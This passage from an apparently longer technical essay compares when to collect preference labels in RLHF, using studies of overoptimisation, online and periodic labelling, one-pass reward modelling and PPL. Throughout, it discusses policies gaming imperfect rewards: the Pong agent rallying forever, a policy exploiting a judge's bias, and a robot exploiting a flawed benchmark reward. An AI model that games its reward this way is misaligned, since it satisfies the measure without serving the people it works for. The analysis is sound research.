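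These measurements date from 2022 and used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods such as DPO well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Policy size may matter more for these methods. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, whereas *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion one under direct preference methods.

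Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of the possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ labels and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

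$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a typical prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays near its starting point cannot choose very selectively. The second applies because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, and the expected best of $n$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2 \log n}$.

If $p$ is 1%, 3,000 labels support a KL divergence of about 4, and 300,000 labels support about 9. Collecting 100 times as many labels therefore raises the greatest possible gain by about 45%, from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations. Moving the policy further than the labels support cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

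Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 labels. Its general form, in which the gain grows with the square root of the smaller of $K$ and $\log M$, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held for several sizes of reward model and for noisy labels. They optimised with best-of-$n$ sampling and a direct reweighting of the starting policy, so the experiments don't show whether full reinforcement learning follows the same curve.

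The formula also describes only early collection. All the labelled replies in the experiments come from the starting policy, and the theorem assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing which replies are good. Because the replies' qualities are independent, finding a good one doesn't help locate a better one. A robot's half-completed flip does help locate a better attempt, and later labelling can build on it. The diminishing returns are therefore a strong reason not to keep enlarging an early batch, but only a weak reason not to label an improved policy's behaviour.

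The newest measurements come from policies that generate fresh samples throughout training while the judge stays fixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories. In each round, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, a language model judge read both and picked the better one, and a DPO update followed. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on story pairs ranked by Reddit users' votes, rated the results.

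One judge with 4 billion parameters, trained to write out its reasoning before each verdict, agreed with the gold model on 83% of a fixed set of test pairs. The judge never received new labels, and the policy it trained climbed to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 by step 460, despite training on fresh samples. In chess, a player with a 302-point lead would expect to take about 85% of the points. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge peaked lower but ended higher, at 542.

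Accuracy on the fixed test pairs was also a poor guide to which judge to use. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate than judges that gave an immediate verdict, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the immediate judges produced policies whose ratings peaked higher. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ratings are uncertain too, because the gold model agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of held-out pairs and may be less reliable on stories from heavily optimised policies. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, a developer who checks a reward model against early pairs and then freezes it has not tested it on the stories the policy writes later in training.

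### Limiting the damage without new labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on new labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced overoptimisation from round to round. Defenders of early collection can reply that a developer can stop training before the policy passes its peak. If the starting policy is already good and the early batch of labels is large, the policy may be good enough at a safe stopping point, and the developer avoids paying to keep labellers available.

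In the first column of the table, a policy that stops at a distance of 2.7 keeps a true score of 1.36 and avoids the entire decline. A KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, they found that the penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance but did not improve the true score at any given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

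Both measures prevent a loss, but neither improves the reward model. If a better reward model lowered $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak in the example would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. A developer who only stops training in time would miss this gain.

The developer also has to know when to stop training. The reward model's score doesn't help, because it keeps rising after the policy's actual quality has peaked. Past runs with similar models may suggest how far the policy can move from its starting point before that happens, and the formulas make these predictions more reliable. Otherwise, someone must compare the current policy's replies with earlier ones. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, enough to detect a change of about five points. These comparisons are also late labels, even if the developer uses them only for measurement.

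**Using a larger reward model.** In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, $\alpha$ barely changed with the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the model grew. With 90,000 labels in every case, larger reward models let the policy move further from its starting point and reach a higher peak in quality. Raychev and colleagues also found that larger judges generally helped, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. This remedy raises the achievable quality instead of only preventing a decline, but it takes more computation, and the larger model still has to extrapolate.

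**Reweighting the old labels.** The early labels include a few pairs that resemble what the policy does now. Ackermann and colleagues give those pairs more influence. For a pair of replies $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)\,\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(b \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the starting one. In the worked-example case, if all replies of a kind count as equally likely, each of the 20 mixed pairs gets a weight of $0.25/0.0099$, or about 25. Together they count as much as 500 ordinary labels. Each pair of plain replies gets a weight of about 0.26, so the 980 of them count as 250.

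Those proportions match what the current policy would produce, except that a quarter of its pairs would contain two worked examples. The early batch probably has no such pair to reweight. If it has one, that pair's label gets a weight of 2,500 and dominates training. Reweighting is correct on average over many possible batches, but any particular batch may lack the comparisons that matter.

To control such weights, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. A weight of a million then becomes 1.014, though weights for long replies can start far larger. The team retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy.

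On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, standard reinforcement learning beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a gold model. Three stages of training with the corrected reward model raised this to 73.6% without any new labels. Both figures are averages over three runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from a different family improved from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about three to four percentage points.

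A separate set of single runs gives some idea of where the improvement came from.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting parts of the learning algorithm | 60.0% |
| Moving the KL reference point, with the old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points between the first and last rows, so a large part of the gain came from letting the policy move further and a smaller part from reweighting the labels. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method. Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with several others that use no new labels, but not with one that collects new labels from the gold model on the latest replies. The improvement therefore shows that the standard method was wasting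 information in its old labels, but it doesn't show how much new labels would have added.

**Ensembles and pessimistic rewards.** A developer can train several reward models on the same labels and trust their scores less when they disagree. Suppose three models score a familiar reply at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a new kind of reply at −1, 1 and 3. Both replies average 1, but a pessimistic rule that uses the lowest score gives the familiar reply 0.9 and the new one −1, so the policy keeps to what the labels cover. Aouad and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that ensembles and pessimistic adjustments can reduce the harm from overoptimisation.

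Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of several reward models as part of their standard method, but their Pong policy still learned to rally forever when all the labels came early. Pessimism, which uses the lowest score instead of the average, is stricter, but it works only where the reward models disagree. If longer answers were better throughout the early batch, every model trained on it may overrate long answers in the same way, and then even the lowest score will be too high.

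When the models disagree about a new kind of reply, it may be worse than the familiar kind or much better. Disagreement sampling would send the reply to the labeller to find out. A pessimistic policy avoids it, so it misses the improvement whenever the highest of the three scores was right.

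## Keeping a reward model and updating it with new labels

If the labeller is still available, the developer can ask about unfamiliar replies instead of avoiding them, and update the reward model with the answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with robots and Atari games. With language models, the main obstacle is the computation needed to update a network with billions of parameters. Developers first handled this by retraining in rounds, but newer methods update the reward model after every small batch of labels.

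### Retraining in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained a chatbot roughly weekly for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the current models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The team added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined set, and trained new policies against them. The crowdworkers then chatted with the new policies.

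An earlier test had shown why this might help. The team split its labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the reward models. Both models gave the policy similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Bai and colleagues attributed the gap to a shortage of labels on high-scoring replies. A policy trained to score highly is a good source of such replies to label.

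The weekly rounds added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 the team had already collected on helpfulness. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 74% of test pairs from the original chatbot, but in only 67% of those from the retrained ones. Good replies are harder to tell apart, so a reward model needs labels on them to learn the finer distinctions.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the new labels. That chatbot also had more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two policies. The first relied on 44,000 comparisons between the original chatbot's replies. The second relied on the same number of comparisons, split equally among replies from the original chatbot, best-of-$n$ sampling (usually the best of 16 replies) and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the second policy.

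The number of labels was equal, so the improvement must have come from something else about them, most likely the quality of the replies they covered. It is unclear how much the weekly policies contributed, since best-of-$n$ sampling also supplies better replies and needs only an early reward model. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the later labels more accurate.

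The weekly rounds also had weaknesses. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, which leaves labellers with less to compare, so the team gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. Crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies still did not match the reward models' predictions.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, cite Meta's Llama 2 as another model that improved significantly through repeated collection and retraining. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the approach effective but expensive and slow. The expense is also why the rounds are large. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), for example, the policy changes only after a large batch of labels because updating a language model is expensive. Within each round, the policy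 trains against a fixed reward model and can still exploit its errors.

### Four ways to use the same number of labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared early collection, retraining in rounds and continuous updating in one set of experiments at Google DeepMind. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which had been trained on example replies but not yet on preferences. The labeller was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scored both replies, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the label at random with that probability, so the lower-scoring reply sometimes won.

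The team had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and maths. Each prompt received one label, and labels arrived in batches of 64. The team used another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 more for evaluation. They measured success by win rate, the average probability that the simulated labeller prefers the trained policy's reply to the starting policy's.

| Method | Replies the labeller compares | Reward model | Policy |
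|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | Fitted to all labels before policy training | Trained against the finished reward model |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy, which changes every 400 batches | Refitted from scratch to all labels so far | Retrained from the starting policy |
| Online | A random two of 16 from the current policy | Adjusted after every batch | Adjusted after every batch |
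| Information-directed | The most informative two of 16 from the current policy | As online, with an added estimate of uncertainty | As online |

A period of 400 batches contains 25,600 labels, so the periodic method completes seven full rounds within 200,000 labels and most of an eighth. With the same number of labels, the online method updates both models 3,125 times.

The offline method is a fairly strong baseline. Its labels are old, but its policy keeps generating new replies during reinforcement learning. The team also saved the policy after every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on the tuning prompts. The simulated labeller's judgements therefore determined the stopping point, and they didn't count towards the label budget. Because this selection avoided the decline that follows overoptimisation, the other methods could beat the offline method only by reaching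 a higher peak win rate.

### Learning from each batch without collapsing

After each batch, the online method adjusts the reward model using the 64 new labels and the usual cross-entropy loss. It then adjusts the policy. For a prompt $X$, a reply $Y$ and an alternative $Y'$, the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \left(p(Y \succ Y' \mid X) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X) - \beta\, \nabla_\theta D$$

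Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that $Y$ beats $Y'$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X)$ is the change in the parameters that makes $Y$ more likely. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, a reply with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of $+0.3$. The program then repeats the calculation with the two replies swapped, and the weaker one gets $-0.3$.

The last term, $D$, penalises the policy for moving away from an anchor. In the usual KL penalty, the anchor is the starting policy. Here it is a running average of the policy's own parameters:

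$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1 - \eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

If $\eta$ were 0.99, the anchor would mostly reflect the last hundred or so updates. The penalty would then limit how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. That suits continuous labelling, because new labels can keep the reward model accurate as the policy moves. All four methods use a moving anchor, so the offline policy can also move far from the replies its labels cover, and the main protection against this is the choice of when to stop training.

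Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number $\varepsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Without it, online training improved the policy for a while, and then performance collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided the collapse, and a lower learning rate delayed it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

The nudge adds the same number to every signal, and it may help by stopping probability from shifting to tokens, or word fragments, that the policy never samples in training and that no label covers. The policy writes its candidate replies by choosing each next token from the five most likely, so adding a constant raises the combined probability of those five on average. If the replies came from the policy's full distribution, the constant's effect would cancel out on average, because making some replies more likely makes others less likely.

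### Choosing pairs with a hundred reward models

The information-directed method changes which pair of replies the labeller sees. Sixteen replies to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 reward models in an ensemble estimates the probability that the first reply would win, and the labeller compares the pair whose estimates have the highest variance. Christiano and colleagues also used this approach, called disagreement sampling, with three separate reward models.

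Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of a hundred models that share one large network, because a hundred separate models with 9 billion parameters each would take far too much compute. Each member adds two small networks to the shared one. One has random weights that never change, and the other is trained on the labels. The fixed networks make the members' predictions differ at the start, and the differences persist until training on the labels brings the predictions into agreement. Together, the small networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

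Asghari and colleagues give an example from their experiments that uses the ensemble before it had received any labels. The prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from food is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would settle which answer is better. So the method probably favours pairs that simply differ in content early in training, and becomes more selective as the ensemble learns from the labels which differences matter.

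The ensemble only chooses questions. A separate reward model, trained on the same labels, scores replies for the policy. Disagreement among the ensemble's 100 members therefore never lowers a reply's score, whereas it would under a pessimistic rule.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier research on choosing informative queries reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

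Asghari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maths question. A person walking at 10 km/h would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h, and the question is how far the person actually walked. The offline policy set up the right equations, but made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the answer choices was correct. The information-directed policy reasoned that an extra 4 km/h takes five hours to add up to 20 km, and correctly answered 50 km. They deliberately picked extreme examples, so this one gives little idea of how often the policies differ.

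They also project that 1 million labels collected with their method would match 1 billion offline labels, a gain of 1,000 times. The projection comes from fitting a curve to the win rates of each method:

$$W(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The number of labels is $n$, the win rate is 50% when $n = a$, and $b$ sets how quickly the win rate then approaches 100%. If the two methods have exponents $b_{\text{new}}$ and $b_{\text{off}}$, setting their win rates equal shows that the gain in labels grows in proportion to

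$$n^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{off}} - 1}$$

For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, $b_{\text{new}}$ must be about 2.2 times $b_{\text{off}}$. At 1.8 times, the gain at 1 million labels would be only about 230, and at 2.5 times it would be about 3,500, so a modest error in the fitted exponents changes the result greatly.

The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the training prompts supplied. The formula makes both win rates approach 100%, but real win rates could level off below that. If the offline method levelled off below the other method's win rate, no number of offline labels could match it. The thousandfold gain, unlike the measured tenfold gain, therefore depends on a curve that nobody has checked at that scale.

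### How much comes from timing

The tenfold gain combines several changes, only some of which concern when labels are collected. The comparison between the offline and periodic methods best isolates the effect of timing. Both train their models the same way and collect labels on random pairs, but the periodic method's later labels cover replies from a newer policy. Asghari and colleagues report that the periodic method did much better, and that shorter periods bring larger improvements. This supports continuing to collect labels even when a developer keeps a reward model.

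However, that comparison cannot explain the result at 20,000 labels. The periodic method's first round takes 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it is still the same as the offline method.

The step from periodic to online involves many more changes. The online method updates after every batch, and it also gets more policy training out of each label. For every labelled prompt, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on a pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 replies, each in both orders. It then trains in the same way on four ordered pairs from an unlabelled prompt, which makes eight ordered pairs per label, compared with two in the offline method. The online method also has the nudge. A developer could add the extra pairs and the nudge to training with a frozen reward model, but none of the four methods does this, so part of the online method's advantage may not come from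 new labels.

The last step, from online to information-directed, isolates the effect of pair selection fairly well. The methods differ in which pair the labeller sees and in the small network that turns the reward model's internal features into a score. The team found that this network did not help the other methods, so the choice of pairs probably explains most of the difference. Asghari and colleagues describe the improvement as large, but they present the win rates only as curves, so it is hard to say how much of the tenfold gain comes from selection.

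Choosing which queries to label can also help when the policy doesn't change. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, updated a reward model as labels arrived and used its uncertainty to choose the next queries. This approach reached high performance with far fewer queries, while the language model stayed fixed. A developer who collects every label before training the policy could therefore still get some of the benefit, as long as they update the reward model between queries.

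Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from new labels, with no reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on the offline method but fell well short of the online one, probably because a reward model can score the other 14 replies to each prompt, as well as replies to prompts without labels, while a direct method learns only from the pair the labeller compared. This is one team's result, and the team cites other work in which direct updates looked promising. Still, it counts against the idea that continuous querying works best without a reward model.

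### The same model as labeller and judge

The same model supplied the labels and measured the win rates. If it has a bias, such as overrating confident answers, a policy can raise its win rate by learning to exploit that bias without becoming more useful to people. This could favour the online methods in particular, because they keep getting labels for their newest replies and so have more chances to learn the simulated labeller's biases than a policy trained only on labels for the starting model's replies.

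The experiments therefore show that continuous querying helps a policy satisfy its simulated labeller with fewer labels. Whether people would see the same improvement depends on how well that labeller matches their preferences between replies from a heavily trained policy. Asghari and colleagues chose a labeller much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complex, as human preferences are. But it applies one consistent set of scores, whereas people disagree. In Bai and colleagues' project, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. To test this directly, people could compare replies from the final offline and online policies without knowing which policy wrote which.

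The work would also be hard to reproduce. Asghari and colleagues say they do not aim to give enough detail for that, and their prompts come from an internal collection. They developed all four methods by trial and error, so the comparison depends on how well they tuned each one. This can matter a lot, since online training collapsed without the nudge.

### Updating without refitting

The periodic method needs more computation as its rounds get shorter, because each round trains the reward model again on all the labels collected so far. Retraining on all the labels is also standard in theoretical work, including *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Over eight equal rounds, the reward model trains on $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ rounds' worth of labels, although the labeller supplied only eight. Retraining after each of 3,125 batches would take about 1,560 times as much reward-model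 training as going through the labels once.

Asghari and colleagues avoid retraining on all the labels by training the reward model only on the newest batch. A few unusual labels could then undo what the model learned from many earlier ones. Li and colleagues propose one-pass reward modelling, which uses each label once but keeps a compact record of how much evidence the earlier labels provided.

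Their method assumes that a reply's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r = \phi^\top w$. The features $\phi$ come from the last layer of a language model, and only the weights $w$ change. For a new label, let $z$ be the difference between the two replies' features, and let $y$ be 1 if the labeller prefers the first reply and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, H^{-1}\big(y - \sigma(z^\top w)\big)\, z$$

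The term in brackets is the error in the reward model's prediction, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The matrix $H$ accumulates evidence from past labels. It starts small, and each label adds $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to it, where $p$ is the predicted probability. Where the labels have provided a lot of evidence, $H$ is large, so the weights change little. After each update, the method also keeps the weights within fixed limits.

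Suppose the reward model has learned from 400 labels on pairs of replies that differ by one unit of length, and it predicts 50% because length made no difference to the labels. Each label adds $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to the record for length, so a record that started at 1 is now 101. With $\eta = 1$, another label in favour of the longer reply adds its own 0.25 to the record and changes the weight on length by $0.5/101.25$, or about 0.005, so the prediction barely moves from 50%. If no earlier pair had differed in length, the same label would change the weight by $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$, and the prediction would rise to about 60%.

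Li and colleagues' method does the same amount of work for each new label, however many labels came before. Refitting the reward model after every label takes work that grows slightly faster than the number of labels so far, because each refit goes through all of them several times. Li and colleagues prove that, when the program chooses the queries, their method has the same kind of guarantee on the final policy as an earlier method that refits every time.

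They tested a practical version with two language models, training each reward model on 6,400 comparisons from a public dataset. The table gives accuracy on test comparisons and training time in seconds.

| Language model and choice of comparisons | Standard fitting | One-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, random | 69.5%, 4,876 s | 69.0%, 1,456 s |
| Llama 3 8B, by uncertainty | 69.8%, 4,982 s | 70.4%, 1,489 s |
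| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 67.4%, 4,653 s | 66.8%, 1,312 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, by uncertainty | 67.3%, 4,701 s | 67.1%, 1,325 s |

One-pass training took less than a third as long as standard fitting and scored within about 0.6 percentage points of it. Choosing comparisons by uncertainty made little difference except in one-pass training with Llama, where it added about 1.5 points. The comparisons came from an existing dataset, so these results show how much time it takes to update a reward model, not how useful it is to label an improving policy's outputs.

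The practical version also simplifies the theory by approximating the matrix $H$. With 4,096 features, the full matrix has about 17 million entries, and Li and colleagues judge that calculating and storing it would take too much compute and memory for large language models. They instead use a method that never writes out the matrix, plus a damping term that grows during training. The damping makes later updates more conservative in general, so the approximation may keep less detail about which features the earlier labels tested.

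Fixed features are a more basic limitation. If the policy starts writing a new kind of reply and the features do not separate the good ones from the bad, new labels cannot help the reward model tell them apart. Asghari and colleagues' online method can adapt further because it updates the large network that produces the features.

Even when the features are adequate, keeping every old label can slow adaptation. One-pass modelling weights labels on abandoned behaviour as heavily as recent ones, so each new label corrects the model less as the record grows. Christiano and colleagues avoided this on Atari by keeping only the latest 3,000 labels, but the reward model then forgets what it learned from earlier ones.

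## Learning directly from a continuing stream of comparisons

A developer can also train the policy directly on the labels, which leaves no reward model to update. Cho and colleagues did this with simulated robot arms in PPL. Their claim about sustained improvement comes from their description of how PPL collects labels.

### Scoring a clip by its regret

A reward model for robots usually scores a clip by adding up the rewards of its steps. Some tasks give nearly all their reward at the moment of success. Every clip that ends earlier then gets about the same total, whether the arm was nearing the object or drifting away from it. PPL scores clips by regret, which spreads the credit more evenly over the steps. If a policy $\pi$ takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, then

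$$\text{regret} = V^{*}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s, a)$$

Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the expected total future reward from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ in that state and then following $\pi$. Both totals include a bonus for varied actions, weighted by $\alpha$. PPL puts each clip's total regret into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the clip with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

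Regret depends on which policy made the clip, because that policy's later mistakes count. Suppose the best policy would earn 20 points on average from some state. A weaker policy makes the right first move but then plays so badly that it would average only 12, so its regret is 8. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), the method of Hejna and colleagues, scores the move as if the best policy took over afterwards, so, leaving the bonus aside, it gives the move no penalty.

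Cho and colleagues call the resulting error "likelihood mismatch." In clips from a mixture of policies, good and bad outcomes can follow the same move. A method that assumes the best policy produced every clip will attribute the difference to chance in the environment and misjudge the move. PPL avoids this by recording which policy produced each clip.

The best policy is unknown during training, so PPL needs a way to calculate regret without it. Cho and colleagues prove that

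$$-\text{regret} = \alpha\left(\log \pi^{*}(a \mid s) - \bar{D}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})\right)$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy and $\bar{D}$ adds up the KL divergences between $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$ over the states that $\pi$ goes on to visit, with later states counting for less. As in DPO, the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of the best one. The practical version looks $L$ steps ahead within the clip and gives step $t$ the score

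$$u_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_b(a_{t+l} \mid s_{t+l})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l} \mid s_{t+l})}$$

with $\pi_b$ the policy that made the clip. The loss for a labelled pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_t \left(u_t^{+} - u_t^{-}\right)\right)$$

where the plus sign marks the preferred clip and the minus sign the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred clip's actions and lowers that of the rejected clip's. If the policy that made a clip was twice as likely as the current policy to take each of the next $L$ actions, the step's score falls by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The recorded probabilities are fixed numbers, so in this version they don't change which actions an update encourages, only how strongly the pair counts. With $L = 0$ the loss is the same as CPL's. If one reference policy made all the clips, Cho and colleagues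 recover DPO.

### What the record adds

Cho and colleagues first tested the record on fixed sets of labels, for six tasks in MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. One set mixed clips from policies that succeeded about 20% and 50% of the time, with a single comparison per clip. Averaged over the six tasks, PPL reached a success rate of 66% and CPL 40%. P-IQL, which trains a reward model on the same labels and then applies reinforcement learning, reached 58%. The gap between PPL and CPL was widest on picking an object out of a bin, where PPL succeeded 84% of the time and CPL 18%.

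PPL and CPL performed about equally well on the label sets that Hejna and colleagues had published, so PPL's advantage depends on the data. When Cho and colleagues withheld the record and had PPL assume that each policy always took the recorded action, its performance dropped slightly on clips from a single policy and substantially on the mixture.

By the end of a run, continuous collection has produced a mixture of stored clips from many versions of the policy, and the training program can identify which version made each one. We can still use older labels without assuming that their clips came from a good policy.

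### A thousand rounds of questions

Online PPL starts with an untrained policy and runs for a million timesteps. Every 1,000 steps, or four episodes, it asks for new labels and updates the policy. Each query compares a 32-step clip from the newest policy with one from a policy chosen at random from the last 25 versions. The program draws three times as many clips from the newest policy as it needs, ranks them by regret relative to that policy, and keeps the top third. It picks the older policy's clips at random.

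Cho and colleagues gave PPL the same total number of labels on each task as Lee and colleagues used for PEBBLE. Dividing this total by 1,000 gives the average number of labels per round. PEBBLE collects its labels in sessions, and the schedule of these sessions determines when the labels run out. The sessions average one label per 37.5 steps on all four tasks below.

| Label budget | Tasks | PPL labels per round | Step at which PEBBLE's labels run out |
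|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Opening a door, pressing a button | 2.5 | 94,000 |
| 5,000 | Opening a door, pressing a button | 5 | 188,000 |
| 10,000 | Opening a door, pressing a button | 10 | 375,000 |
| 25,000 | Sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer | 25 | 938,000 |
| 50,000 | Sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer | 50 | 1,875,000 |

The last two rows weaken the contrast that Cho and colleagues draw with reward-model methods, which they describe as collecting preferences mostly early in training. PEBBLE does stop collecting them well before a million steps on the door and button tasks. On the sweeping and drawer tasks, however, 25,000 labels last for 94% of a million-step run, and 50,000 would outlast it. With these settings, PEBBLE also collects preferences continuously on two of the five tasks in the comparison. Lee and colleagues did not test the fifth task, sliding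 a plate, so their settings give no label budget for it.

PPL also trains on old labels more than its schedule suggests. Each update makes a fixed number of passes over all the labels collected so far, so a label from the first round is used in 1,000 updates and a label from the last round in one. If labels arrive evenly, those from the first half of the run make up about 75% of the labels used in training, counting each reuse. By step 900,000, a new round adds only about 0.1% to the stored set, so a large change in the policy's behaviour would take many rounds to show up in the training data.

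### A comparison that changes more than timing

Cho and colleagues call online PPL's average success rate across the five tasks comparable to PEBBLE's. Online PPL used 8.8% as many parameters and skipped PEBBLE's exploration phase. It needs fewer parameters because it has neither a reward model nor a critic, the network that estimates long-run reward in PEBBLE's learning algorithm.

This is a good result for a simple method, but it is little evidence about when to ask for preferences, because PPL and PEBBLE differ in almost every part of the training loop, including the loss, the choice of clips and their length. The labellers apparently differ too: Cho and colleagues trained a critic to supply PPL's labels, while PEBBLE's simulated labeller adds up the true reward over each clip. A critic can estimate the reward that will follow a clip, so its labels give the policy more information than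 the reward within 32 steps. They also suit PPL's loss, which assumes that the labeller judges regret.

A tie is hard to interpret with so many differences. Continuous collection may have helped PPL a great deal and made up for the missing exploration phase, or it may just as plausibly have contributed nothing, with PPL's performance due entirely to the regret score.

The additional online experiments vary the number of labels and how many steps PPL looks ahead, but no run stops the queries early. Cho and colleagues show learning curves for each of the five tasks and find that more labels generally lead to better performance. A larger budget adds labels to every round, so this test changes the amount of feedback but not its timing. To test the claim, Cho and colleagues could have given two PPL runs 10,000 labels each and the same number of policy updates, with the labels spread over all 1,000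 rounds in one run and over the first 300 in the other.

The theory also doesn't guarantee improvement over time. The proof concerns how to express regret, and a related result describes the best policy for a given set of clips. Neither covers what happens as the policy generates new clips and gets new labels.

Progress could also stall while the questions continue. PPL has no exploration strategy beyond the randomness of its policy. If an arm always approaches a drawer from the wrong side, the labeller can only choose among wrong approaches, however many questions it answers. Cho and colleagues found online training "quite sensitive" to how they sampled the queries. This is hard to reconcile with the word "ensures", because the same schedule can work well or badly depending on which clips the program picks.

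Two studies suggest why the choice matters so much. Heo et al., in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that queries that stay close to the current policy can give overly localised guidance. Their method keeps a reward model, which they reset from time to time because it can overfit to early feedback. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *DAPPER*, say that many preference-based methods are inefficient because they compare clips from a single policy, which are too alike. PPL should reduce this problem by pairing new and older policies, but the last 25 versions cover only about 25,000 steps. When the policy changes slowly, even the oldest of them may behave much like the newest.

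More labels also can't correct a fault in the labeller's standard. In the fixed-label door-opening experiments, PPL collected the highest reward of all the methods but had a relatively low success rate. Cho and colleagues attribute this to an imprecise reward function in the benchmark, which a policy can exploit. Their simulated labeller learned its standard from the same reward function. Querying it throughout training would therefore probably have reinforced the exploit, whereas a person watching the clips could have seen that the door was still shut.

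### Few other direct methods keep asking

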